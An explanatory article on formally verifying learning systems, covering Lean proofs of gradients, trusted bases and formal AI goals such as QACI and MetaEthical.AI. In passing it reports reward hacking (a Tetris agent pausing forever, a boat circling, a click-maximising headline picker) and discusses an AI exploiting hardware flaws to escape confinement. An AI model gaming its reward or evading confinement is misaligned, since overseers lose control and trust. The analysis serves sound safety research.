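# Formal Specification of AI Objectives and Verified Implementations of Learning Systems

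## What does it mean to certify a learning system?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written description requires. Chip designers use it routinely, and it has worked well for device drivers and other software whose required behavior can be stated exactly. Learning systems are harder to verify. A programmer writes a learning procedure, an algorithm that turns data or experience into a trained model. The trained model is a network with fixed weights, often billions of them, that no person chose. Certifying such a system means giving a machine-checkable proof about some part of it, so calling a system certified means little without specifying which part.

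### From intention to trained model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a summarising program, trained at OpenAI, that shows the parts in order. The researchers' intention was to produce good summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. A learning system needs a quantity to raise or lower, called its objective, so they replaced the intention with one. Their objective was a score from a second network, trained on people's choices among sample summaries, minus a penalty for drifting away from natural language. The learning procedure was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a summary, the summary is scored, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Someone then has to write that procedure as a source program, which a compiler turns into instructions for a particular processor. Running those instructions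 produces the trained model.

Each step from one of these to the next is a link in a chain, and each link needs its own argument.

| Link | What a proof of it would establish |
|---|---|
| Intention to objective | No proof is possible, because an intention is not a mathematical object |
| Objective to learning procedure | The procedure, carried out exactly, improves the objective under stated conditions |
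| Learning procedure to source program | The program performs the steps of the procedure on every input |
| Source program to compiled code on hardware | The machine's instructions do what the source program means |
| Compiled code to trained model | The model that comes out has some stated property |

A proof guarantees only what it states. For example, proving that a source program faithfully implements the learning procedure does not show that the compiler is correct or that the objective is sensible. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers distinguish three specifications to describe where results can differ from intentions: the ideal specification (what people want), the design specification (the blueprint that engineers build from) and the revealed specification (the behaviour that results).

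Proving something about the trained model itself requires a statement of what the model should do, and for many tasks nobody has one. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) gives the example of a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. It is hard to imagine a formula that defines a human in a camera image. The paper suggests specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is easy to write down, but proving that the car meets it requires a mathematical model of rush-hour traffic.

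### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and the implementation is the program itself. In Seshia and colleagues' general scheme, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked, and returns yes or no according to whether the system satisfies the property. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

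A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests take little effort and catch many bugs early, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, says that tests provide confidence and proofs provide a guarantee, and he regards the two as complementary.

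De Moura's own showcase illustrates why. An AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, the programming language and proof system he created. It proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data at every compression level and for every input under one gigabyte, which is more than any test suite could cover. But a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The new version also passed the library's existing tests, which such a pair would presumably fail.

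Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants, software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a machine checks. They combine a programming language, a language for stating theorems and tools for constructing proofs, so a developer can write a program and a theorem about it side by side. The developer builds the proof with tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. Tactics can be elaborate, and some have bugs, but the bugs do limited harm because every tactic must eventually produce a complete formal proof. The proof kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks each step of that proof. De Moura wants a kernel of a few thousand lines, short enough for a person to audit completely.

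### A worked example: the gradient of softplus

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, introduced Certigrad, a machine learning system with a machine-checked proof about its gradients. They explain their method on a toy problem that fits on a page. Softplus is the function log(1 + exp x). Training a network that contains it requires its gradient, which for a function of one variable is just the derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. A program f for this gradient has the following specification:

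> For every real number x, f(x) equals the derivative of log(1 + exp x) at x.

The specification fixes what f must return but not how f computes it. Suppose a programmer misremembers some calculus and writes f(x) = 1/(1 + exp x). A test at x = 0 gives 1/2, which is the correct answer there, so the program passes.

In Lean the programmer would instead state, as a theorem, that this program meets the specification, and then try to prove it. The first tactic introduces an arbitrary real number x. The next replaces the names of the functions with their definitions, so that the goal becomes an equation between 1/(1 + exp x) and the derivative of log(1 + exp x). A further tactic applies the rules of differentiation. The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u; here u is 1 + exp x, whose derivative is exp x. Lean then displays what is left to prove:

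```
x : ℝ  ⊢  1 / (1 + exp x) = exp x / (1 + exp x)
```

The assumptions are to the left of the symbol ⊢, and the goal is to the right. Here the only assumption is that x is a real number. No sound proof can close this goal, because it is false. At x = 1, the left side of the equation is about 0.27 and the right side is about 0.73. The two sides are equal only when exp x = 1, that is, at x = 0, which was the input of the lucky test.

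The stuck goal also shows how to fix the program. Its right side came from the specification alone, so it is the expression the program should have returned, exp x/(1 + exp x). Once the programmer makes that change, the two sides are identical and the old proof script succeeds. Selsam and colleagues point out that one could start the proof without a program and read the program off the goal.

Almost any second test would have caught such a simple mistake, provided the tester had the right answers from another source. At x = π, for example, the corrected program returns 0.958576 and the mistaken one would return 0.041424. Errors are harder to find in full training systems. A wrong gradient there stalls training, but noisy data, a badly chosen model or numerical instability can do the same, so developers tend to blame those first. This is Selsam and colleagues' main argument for proof in machine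 learning, and it holds even though the mistake in the toy example is easy to catch.

Strictly, the theorem does not cover the figure 0.958576. The theorem is about real numbers, which are infinite objects that no computer can store, while Lean computed the figure with floating-point numbers, which are fixed-length approximations. The difference is usually tiny, but in double-precision arithmetic exp x becomes too large to store once x passes about 710. The numerator and denominator of exp x/(1 + exp x) then both become infinite, and the proven program returns an error value instead of a number very close to 1.

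An engineer would avoid this by writing 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which equals the other formula for every real x and behaves well for large x. An efficient program refines a simpler description when the description allows every behaviour of the program, and a proof that the two formulas agree is a small example of such refinement. Verification projects rely heavily on refinement. de Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct, treating it as the specification, and proving the fast program equivalent to it. But proving the two formulas equivalent does not show why the robust one is preferable, since they are the same function over the real numbers.

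### What one false axiom does

The softplus proof used the rules for differentiating log and exp, which Selsam and colleagues assumed rather than derived from first principles. A statement that a proof assistant accepts without proof is called an axiom. Axioms save a great deal of work, but a careless one destroys the value of everything that depends on it.

Their example is the rule x/x = 1, which looks harmless and omits the condition that x must not be 0. With it, one can argue:

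0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

The second step replaces 1 with 0/0, which the axiom permits, and the last step uses the axiom again in the other direction. The rest is ordinary algebra. Once 0 = 1, any real number r satisfies r = r · 1 = r · 0 = 0, so all real numbers are equal. The stuck softplus goal can now be proved, and the mistaken program 1/(1 + exp x) receives a machine-checked certificate of correctness. Every other statement becomes provable too, because 0 = 1 contradicts the provable fact that 0 ≠ 1, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual gives a smaller example, assuming a falsehood and deriving 2 = 5 from it in one line.

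The proof kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, but it cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those inherited from other theorems. Three standard axioms are normal in this list, and any others are worth examining.

How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. Selsam and colleagues deliberately worked for a time with axioms that lacked some conditions, because they thought an honest developer was extremely unlikely to exploit the flaw by accident. When they later repaired the axioms, they didn't have to change the program. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one project with human authors. The current Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside code written to mislead.

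### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold of the running system, but that nobody has proved. The strictest checking procedure in the Lean manual rechecks a proof outside the environment that built it and can use independent checkers. Even then, Lean's logic must be sound, the checking tools and their sandbox must work, no bug may affect all the checkers at once, and the theorem must state the right thing. Such assumptions can fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that let a bogus proof of that theorem show as checked in Lean.

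Running the program adds the compiler, the runtime library, the operating system and the processor to the trusted base, unless someone has proved them correct too, as the CompCert project set out to do for a C compiler and the seL4 project for an operating-system kernel. A project can sometimes choose what to trust. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to published statistics to protect privacy, bypasses the Lean compiler and extracts its code with a purpose-built tool. According to a June 2026 talk on Lean, SampCert's trusted base therefore includes the extraction tool but not the compiler.

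The zlib rewrite gave an unusually direct measurement of where such a boundary lies. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes described having an AI agent test the code with fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed inputs. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew had been proved correct. After about 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct and which other Lean programs share. These results are strong evidence for the parts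 of the system that the proofs covered.

### Two kinds of gap

A system has an implementation gap when what it does in operation differs from its specification, and a specification gap when the specification differs from what people wanted. OpenAI's 2019 project had both.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a summarisation experiment that shows the specification gap. The researchers had hoped for a model that would condense a text in its own words, but the one they trained purely on human judgements mostly copied. On Reddit posts, 71% of its output sentences were taken whole from the source, and on news articles 98% were. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time respectively. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. Copying is also quick to check, so raters in a hurry had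 a reason to favour it. The paper acknowledges a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn and what the raters evaluated. A flawless proof of the training program would still have certified this outcome, because the system did raise the score it was given.

The implementation gap arose when a bug introduced during a routine code cleanup flipped the sign of the reward. The system, which was learning to continue short texts, was now being trained to produce text that would get the lowest ratings. Normally that would have led to gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Because the raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit writing, the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the opening text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training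 had finished. A proof could have helped here, because a theorem that each update moves the model, on average, towards higher reward would have stopped being provable as soon as the sign changed.

Gaps of this second kind still occur at the largest developers. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error in training its model Claude Mythos Preview had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, contrary to the company's stated practice. A specification could express the rule this error broke by requiring that the reward stay the same when only the reasoning text changes.

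## What can be written down as an AI's objective?

A theorem about rising reward could have caught the flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 project because a reward is a number, and nobody needs to interpret whether a number went up. Nearly every learning system has an exact objective of this sort. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, it is usually an average loss:

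```
L(w) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_w(xₙ), yₙ) ]
```

Here w stands for the model's weights, f_w(x₁) is its output on the first example, y₁ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far apart the two are. The learning procedure looks for weights that make L small. In reinforcement learning the objective is an expected reward:

```
J(π) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]
```

The policy π is the rule the system uses to pick its actions, r₁ is the reward at the first step, E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

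Neither formula implies that training will succeed. Proving that it will requires a learning guarantee, which is a theorem about the learning procedure. A convergence theorem states that the weights approach a minimum of L under certain conditions. An error bound might state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's loss on new data is within ε of the lowest loss any model of its type could reach. Proof assistants have checked some theorems of this kind.

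A few researchers have also tried to formalize the purposes of the people who use a system. This is much harder, and a system can have a sound objective and a sound learning guarantee without it.

### An example with two headlines

Suppose a news site has two headlines for one story. Readers click on the accurate headline 10% of the time and on the misleading one 30% of the time. The editors want readers to be correctly informed, but the program that chooses the headline receives a reward of 1 for each click and 0 otherwise. It learns by showing each headline to n randomly chosen readers and then choosing the one with more clicks.

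Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, limits the chance that this procedure picks the wrong headline. If the click rates differ by Δ and n readers see each headline, the program settles on the less clicked one with probability at most exp(−nΔ²). With n = 250 and Δ = 0.2, that is exp(−10), or less than one in 20,000. A proof assistant could check both the theorem and the program.

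The guarantee holds and the program maximises its objective, so the site misleads its readers almost every time. The editors get the headline they wanted only if the procedure makes a mistake. Testing each headline on 500 readers instead of 250 reduces the chance of a mistake to below one in 400 million, so a stronger guarantee makes it more certain that the site will mislead its readers.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a misspecified reward as one reason a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe AI, gave two well-known examples in an interview with Will Petillo: a program that "wins" at Tetris by pausing the game forever, and one that wins a boat race by driving in endless circles.

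The obvious fix for the news site, rewarding accuracy as well as clicks, requires a formula for accuracy.

### Tasks that nobody can define

The same difficulty arises in perception, as with the self-driving car that has to recognise humans. Seshia and colleagues think it may even be impossible to specify a learned component if its task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person.

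Their alternative, a minimum distance for the whole car, shifts much of the difficulty to modeling the car's surroundings. A traffic model that allows for everything other drivers might do produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Seshia and colleagues suggest that the car should identify which assumptions about its surroundings are enough to guarantee the distance, then monitor them as it drives. If one fails, the car can tell a human operator why it may not be able to keep its distance. Ideally the assumptions would be as weak as possible, but engineers may have to accept stronger ones that take less computation to check and are easier to understand.

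The learned component still needs testing, and for that purpose Seshia and colleagues would accept a "likely specification", which software infers from examples of the component's behaviour. They also point out that formal methods typically use requirements that a system either meets or fails, while machine learning uses costs and rewards. A car that comes a centimetre too close to a cyclist and a car that hits one both fail a minimum-distance requirement. Logics that measure how fully a requirement is met would distinguish the two cases and give a learning procedure a score to improve.

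One could also try to learn the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, and engineers have used it to model drivers. But as Seshia and colleagues note, its accuracy depends on the data and on which features of the situation the designers coded by hand. If the designers leave out a feature that drivers care about, the inferred reward will not include it.

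Specifying a larger system works if someone can state what it should do, as they can for a car. A general-purpose AI much more capable than people could affect almost anything people care about, and nobody has a formula for all of that. The main attempts at a formal goal therefore specify it indirectly, by defining a process that would work out what people want and making its result the AI's objective.

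### QACI: a formula for what someone would have answered

QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), from the research organisation Orthogonal, is a formula whose value depends on what a particular person would have answered if asked how an AI should act. Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, and Leake explained the reasoning in a companion dialogue.

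The scheme begins with a real person using a computer to generate a very large file of random bits, called the question blob, and reading it straight away. In reality the file is noise, and nothing more happens. But if it ever contained a readable question, the person plans to think about it for perhaps a week and save their answer in a second file, the answer blob. The answer would include a signature computed from its own text and the question, so that a similar file is unlikely to occur by chance. The AI starts running only after all this.

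The formula then has to find the question blob without using words such as "Earth" or "computer". It ranges over every universe that some computation could generate, and in each one it considers pairs of programs, f and g. The program f splits a complete state of the universe, ω, into the blob b and everything else, τ. The program g puts a state back together from τ and any blob b′ of the same length:

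```
f(ω) = (b, τ)        g(b′, τ) = ω′        f(ω′) = (b′, τ)
```

If a universe's whole state is 01101011 and the blob is 0110, then f returns (0110, 1011), and g applied to (0000, 1011) gives 00001011, the same universe with a different blob.

Many pairs of programs would pass this test, including perverse ones, so the formula weights them. In simplified form:

```
weight of (f, g) = simplicity of (f, g) × past that ω and ω′ share / running time
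```

A program that contained the blob instead of finding it in the world would be enormous, so it would get almost no weight. The shared-past factor favours replacements that leave the world's earlier history unchanged.

The formula then replaces the random file with the text "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length, and follows this counterfactual universe forward until it contains an answer blob with a matching signature. It counts only the matches closest in time to the question, because an AI built later in that universe could fill the future with forged answers.

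The formula treats the answer as a mathematical function that gives every possible action a number between 0 and 1. One week is a short time to decide how a powerful AI should act, so the answer can itself call QACI with a new question. In effect, the person can pass notes to further copies of themselves and set up parallel copies in case one is, in Leake's example, hit by a truck. Leake regards this as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

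What remains is to combine the possible worlds. Two further blobs, one from before the question and one from between the question and the AI's launch, help to pick out the right universe. They might contain a copy of Wikipedia. If h is a hypothesis about which universe is real and where the blobs are in it, the final score of an action a is, in simplified form:

```
Score(a) = Σ W(h) · u_h(a)
```

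W(h) is the weight of the hypothesis, and u_h(a) is the average rating that the answers found under h give to a. Leake and Persson also consider replacing this average with a bargaining rule, to stop some scoring functions from threatening others.

The result is a function that scores the AI's actions. Utility functions usually rate whole worlds, but Leake and Persson saw no advantage in constructing one that does. The AI outputs a single action, such as a command for a Linux computer, and then halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI.

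### Which parts of QACI cannot be computed?

No computer could evaluate this score. The definition allows only programs f and g that halt on every input, and Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can reliably identify such programs. The formula also allows the person's answer to be any mathematical expression, and no algorithm can evaluate all of those. Other parts are computable in principle but infeasible in practice. For example, the programs must work for every possible replacement of the question blob, and a one-gigabyte file has 2^8,000,000,000 possible replacements.

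Leake replies that the AI only needs to make good guesses. Anyone can make a sensible guess about whether the person in the next room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the Pope's uncle, even though answering from first principles would mean computing the history of the universe up to that room. *The formal goal is a pointer* extends this reply by arguing that a superintelligent AI would understand human values better than people do. So if the formula does lead to those values, the AI would notice and work them out by some quicker route.

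The AI would also notice if the formula led to a different goal, and would then pursue that goal instead. The reply answers the objection that QACI is uncomputable, but nobody can run the formula to see whether it gives sensible results. Almost any second test would have exposed the mistake in the softplus program from the previous section, whereas a mistake in QACI has to be found by studying the formula itself. A reader of Leake's dialogue worried that an AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all, and would prefer a system whose capabilities people could increase gradually.

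Leake also acknowledges that someone might launch a dangerous AI during the counterfactual week, and that hostile intelligences elsewhere might forge blobs. Another gap is that the score covers only the AI's official output, while a running computer can affect the world in other ways, such as by exploiting flaws in its own hardware. Leake's answer to this is strict confinement, which the formula does not provide. Building an AI that tries to maximise the score is a separate problem, often called inner alignment.

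### MetaEthical.AI: a goal read from brains

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, which infers what people value without asking them any questions. It uses a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and assumes unlimited computing power.

For each brain, the first step is to find a decision algorithm, which is an abstract description of the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. The description must match the brain's causal structure, summarise its behaviour compactly and portray the person as being as reasonable as the facts allow. The next step is to assign meanings to the parts of that algorithm. The simplest parts refer to the brain's own sensory states, and the rest are logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this sensation".

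Ku's method also looks for higher-order preferences, which concern what to value and how to decide. A smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to be rid of the craving has both an ordinary preference and a higher-order one. The method simulates many ways the person might develop, and gives more weight to those in which their values change because of their own higher-order standards. It treats changes that come from noise, bias or mere association as distortions. Finally, it merges the results using a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking.

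Ku programmed this in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory. The main function takes the world model and the brain models as inputs. The code is more an executable definition than a usable program, because nobody has such a model of a human brain and it is written for an infinitely powerful computer. Ku estimated that about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, mostly the easier ones. The only uncomputable part that Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), which could be replaced with a finite approximation. The rest is computable in principle, but would take an amount of computation that Ku called "super-duper exponentially exponential".

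Ku reports that writing the definition as code repeatedly revealed that a seemingly straightforward component needed more philosophical work first. But executable code can still contain a specification gap. A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* pointed out that the social welfare function ranked outcomes from best to worst without measuring how much better one was than another. Such a ranking cannot determine whether a middling outcome is preferable to a coin toss between the best and the worst, and an AI that acts under uncertainty faces choices like that all the time. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles instead of outcomes.

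A more fundamental objection appears in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical AI with Questions from Stuart*, where one reader argued that what a person wants depends partly on the world outside the brain. The reader compared the brain to a thermostat, which opens and closes a switch. Nobody can say what temperature it is "trying" to reach without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that people refer to outside things by describing them, as in "whatever causes this sensation", and that the description itself is in the brain. If the thermostat comparison is right, the method's second stage must start from more than a brain.

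Another reader preferred Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal for indirect normativity, which simulates whole people reflecting and assumes less moral theory. Ku answered that simulating a whole person includes simulating their biases, and that the simulated people might stagnate or slowly go mad in such strange circumstances. The same worry applies to QACI, which uses long chains of copies passing notes to each other. Ku's alternative avoids this problem only if the theory of higher-order preferences is correct.

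### Kosoy's search for guarantees

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from learning guarantees and tries to extend them until they cover what people want. The basic tool is regret:

```
Regret(T) = reward of the best policy over T steps − reward the learner collects
```

If regret provably grows more slowly than T, the learner's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. But the headline program has very low regret, so a regret bound is useful only if the reward is well chosen. Kosoy told Petillo that she wants a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, and then algorithms that provably satisfy it. If a full proof isn't possible, she would accept one that relies on well-supported conjectures, as proofs in cryptography do.

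One starting point for the agenda is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, assigns higher probability to simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable because some of those programs never halt and no algorithm can tell which. Kosoy adds that it would also be unsafe without the right utility function. She hopes to replace its hypotheses with a set rich enough to describe the world that still allows efficient learning, but has not found one yet.

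A further defect of AIXI is that it assumes the world is simpler than the agent. Real agents live in a world too complicated for them to simulate, which may even contain others who are simulating them. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, which she explained on a podcast, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent has a convex set C of them, meaning that if two distributions are in the set then so is every mixture of the two. It chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

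```
choose π to maximise   min over P in C of  E_P[ U | π ]
```

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. If it judges each option by its worst-case average, it values a ticket that pays 10 on heads at 4, so it prefers a certain 5. An agent that assumed the midpoint, 0.55, would value the ticket at 5.5 and take it. The worst-case rule lets an agent reason about a world it can only partly describe, and regret bounds carry over to this setting. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Diffractor and Kosoy) proposes a framework in which each decision comes with a convex set of probabilities.

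Physicalist Superimitation (formerly PreDCA), described in Kosoy's *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, is the part of the agenda that addresses human wishes. It treats a person as a computation that the universe is running. The AI would work out which computations are running, which of those are agents, and, using cause and effect, which agent is its user. It would then infer the user's values from their thought processes as well as their behaviour, assuming that people are still learning and sometimes make mistakes.

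Kosoy describes this protocol as only semi-formal. A reader showed that a conjecture in the status report was false as stated, and Kosoy agreed at once and listed possible repairs. Such corrections are normal in mathematics, but this one also shows how far the work is from a finished specification. The theory does not yet apply to today's large models, because nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. Kosoy hopes that such an account will arrive and connect with her theory, or that the theory will lead to new algorithms.

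### The case for formal goals, and the objections

The main argument for specifying an objective mathematically is that ordinary concepts shift as a system learns. People used to class whales as fish. A system told to protect fish would have stopped protecting whales once it learned modern zoology, even though its instructions hadn't changed. An AI that keeps revising its picture of the world, or redesigns itself, might similarly revise its ideas of "person" or "harm". A mathematical expression keeps its value whatever the system comes to believe. Leake builds on this by making QACI's score the output of a deterministic program with no input. The AI can improve its estimate of the score but can't change the score itself.

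The argument is sound, but it covers only the expression. A set of blobs and a rule for weighting universes tie QACI's formula to people on Earth. If a forged blob dominated the weights, the formula would be just as stable but would express somebody else's wishes.

Even if the formula reaches the intended person, it is not obvious whose judgement it should use. A reader of *The formal goal is a pointer* asked whether QACI would have worked with Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, as the person answering. The person who replied was 60% confident that almost everyone would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. They conceded that the problem was huge if this was wrong, but said the most likely candidates for the role were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. That is a weak basis for such a consequential choice.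 The reader would not have trusted even their own extrapolated values, because someone given control of the universe may come to want different things from someone living in a normal society. The reader proposed designing a process of public deliberation that most people could justifiably trust, and pointing the AI at that.

Including more people makes it harder to agree on objectives. Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a group of agents, including humans, trying to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. Nayebi proves that once either the group or the list is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the difficulty of reaching agreement. Ku's method includes everyone from the start, but it needs a social welfare function, and choosing one is itself a moral decision.

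Before the system understands its goal, it can only guess at the value of a huge formula, and it might be confident enough to act and still be badly wrong. The same reader pressed this point, and the reply, again with about 60% confidence, was that an AI would probably be less prone than people to overconfidence and self-deception. The reply also suggested adapting a "Hippocratic principle" to QACI, but did not work out how. The reader doubted the optimism, since developers already penalise models for saying things they dislike and may come to penalise them for thinking such things, which could teach self-deception. QACI does deal with part of the problem, because the person's answer lies in the AI's past and the AI gains nothing by manipulating that person into a more convenient one. It could still harm living people while gathering evidence about what the answer would have been.

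Many people doubt that ethics can be written as a formula, because moral judgement relies on recognising cases that no one can fully describe. Defenders of QACI can answer that their formula contains no ethics and only identifies someone who can make such judgements. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* compared this to gold, which people could identify as the yellow metal prized throughout history long before anyone knew its atomic number.

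This is a good answer to the objection that values are too complicated to write down, but the form of the formula still carries moral assumptions. QACI turns every consideration into a number between 0 and 1 and, in its simplest version, averages those numbers across possible worlds. A person who believed that some acts are wrong whatever the stakes could score them at 0, but a high enough score in other worlds would outweigh it. The reader who asked about Mao made a similar point, that some moral theories are incompatible with maximising expected utility, and was told that those theories are almost certainly wrong.

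## How can a training program be proved to compute the right gradients?

A gradient is far easier to specify than a person's values, because calculus defines it exactly. It lists the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's weights. A training program uses the gradient at every step to adjust the weights, so an error in it can affect everything the model learns. The softplus proof covered the gradient of a single function. Certigrad, which Selsam and colleagues also wrote in Lean, computes gradients for whole models, including models that make random choices as they run, and comes with a machine-checked proof that these gradients are right on average.

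To show why such a proof is worth the effort, Selsam and colleagues cite a case from Theano, a machine learning library. Theano had been in development for almost ten years when a user reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The team ran experiments and compared other systems before agreeing that the most likely cause was an implementation error. When Selsam and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had found the error or worked out which other models it affected.

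Certigrad's developers describe it as the first application of machine-checked proof to developing machine learning systems. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026) cites an older work by Mayero, who used a theorem prover to show that an algorithm for computing derivatives was correct. So Certigrad is probably the first verified system for training models, but not the first verified program for computing derivatives.

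### Losses that depend on chance

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, runs a model forwards to get a loss and then works backwards through the same steps, applying the chain rule at each one. This is enough when every step is a differentiable function. But some models draw random numbers partway through, and a program learning to play a game may face an opponent whose moves it can't predict. The loss is then an average over all possible outcomes, and there are usually far too many to add up.

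*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) introduced a general way to handle such losses. A stochastic computation graph is a diagram of a calculation whose arrows never form a loop. Its input nodes hold values from outside, such as the model's parameters. A deterministic node computes a function of the nodes that point to it, while a stochastic node draws a random value from a distribution that depends on the nodes pointing to it. Some nodes are costs, and the loss is the expected value of their sum. In Certigrad, the costs are the leaves, which are the nodes with no outgoing arrows.

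Schulman and colleagues proved that the following quantity, which a program can compute from one random run of the graph, has the right average:

```
estimate =  Σ over random nodes w:  (d/dθ log p(w)) · (total cost downstream of w)
          + Σ over costs c:         dc/dθ
```

Here θ is a parameter and p(w) is the probability, or probability density, of the value drawn at w. Each sum includes only the nodes that θ reaches without passing through another random node. The upper line accounts for θ's effect on how likely each outcome is, and the lower line for its direct effect on the costs.

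### A two-node example

Take a parameter θ and two nodes. The first node, x, is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The second is the cost, c = x². The expected value of x² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the gradient is easy to find by hand:

```
E[c] = θ² + 1        gradient = 2θ
```

The correct gradient at θ = 1 is therefore 2. Larger graphs rarely have such a convenient formula for the expected cost, so a program has to estimate the gradient from samples.

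Ordinary backpropagation would return 0 here. Once the program has drawn x = 1.5, say, the cost is 2.25, and θ appears nowhere in the step from x to c. It matters only because it changes the chance of drawing each x. The upper line of Schulman and colleagues' formula captures this effect:

```
log p(x) = −(x − θ)²/2 + constant
d/dθ log p(x) = x − θ
estimate = (x − θ) · x²
```

With θ = 1, a draw of 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.125, a draw of 0.5 gives −0.125, and a draw of 3 gives 18. None of these is 2. To find the average, write x as θ + z, where z has mean 0 and variance 1:

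```
E[(x − θ)·x²] = E[z·(θ + z)²] = θ²·E[z] + 2θ·E[z²] + E[z³] = 0 + 2θ + 0
```

The estimate is right on average for every value of θ, though almost never on a single draw. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

Testing a program like this is slow. At θ = 1 the estimate has variance 30, so the average of N draws has a standard error of √(30/N). A bug that made the average 1% too low would give 1.98 instead of 2. For that discrepancy to be at least twice the standard error, a tester would need about 300,000 draws, even for one parameter of one tiny graph whose true gradient is already known.

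### The specification

Selsam and colleagues ask of every graph what the calculation above showed for one. If g is a graph with n nodes, X₁ to Xₙ are the values at those nodes in a random run, and bprop is the backpropagation program, then:

```
E[ bprop(g, θ, X₁…Xₙ) ]  =  ∇θ E[ cost(g, X₁…Xₙ) ]
```

The left side is the average output of the program, and the right side is the gradient, with respect to θ, of the average total cost. A mathematician would understand this at once, but Lean requires unambiguous notation, and everyday notation for gradients is ambiguous. For instance, ∇f(g(θ)) could mean the gradient of f at the point g(θ), or the gradient of the combined function f(g(θ)). If f(u) = u² and g(θ) = 3θ, then at θ = 1 the two readings give 6 and 18. A statement in Lean has to specify which function to differentiate and at which point.

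The specification doesn't limit how much the program's output can vary around the average. If zero-mean noise with a variance in the millions were added to every gradient, the equation would still hold, but training would be hopeless. The specification also covers only the gradients, not the rule that uses them to update the weights.

### One definition for proofs and for sampling

Proving a theorem about a random program requires a mathematical description of a probability distribution for calculating expected values, but running the program requires a procedure that produces samples. If a programmer writes the description and the procedure separately, the theorem might be about one distribution while the computer samples from another.

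In Certigrad the programmer writes a single description, which Lean can convert into either form. There are three ways to build one. The command *sample* draws from a built-in distribution such as the normal, *det* returns a value without randomness, and *compose* passes the result of one description to the next. The two-node example is a composition that draws x and then returns the pair (x, x²).

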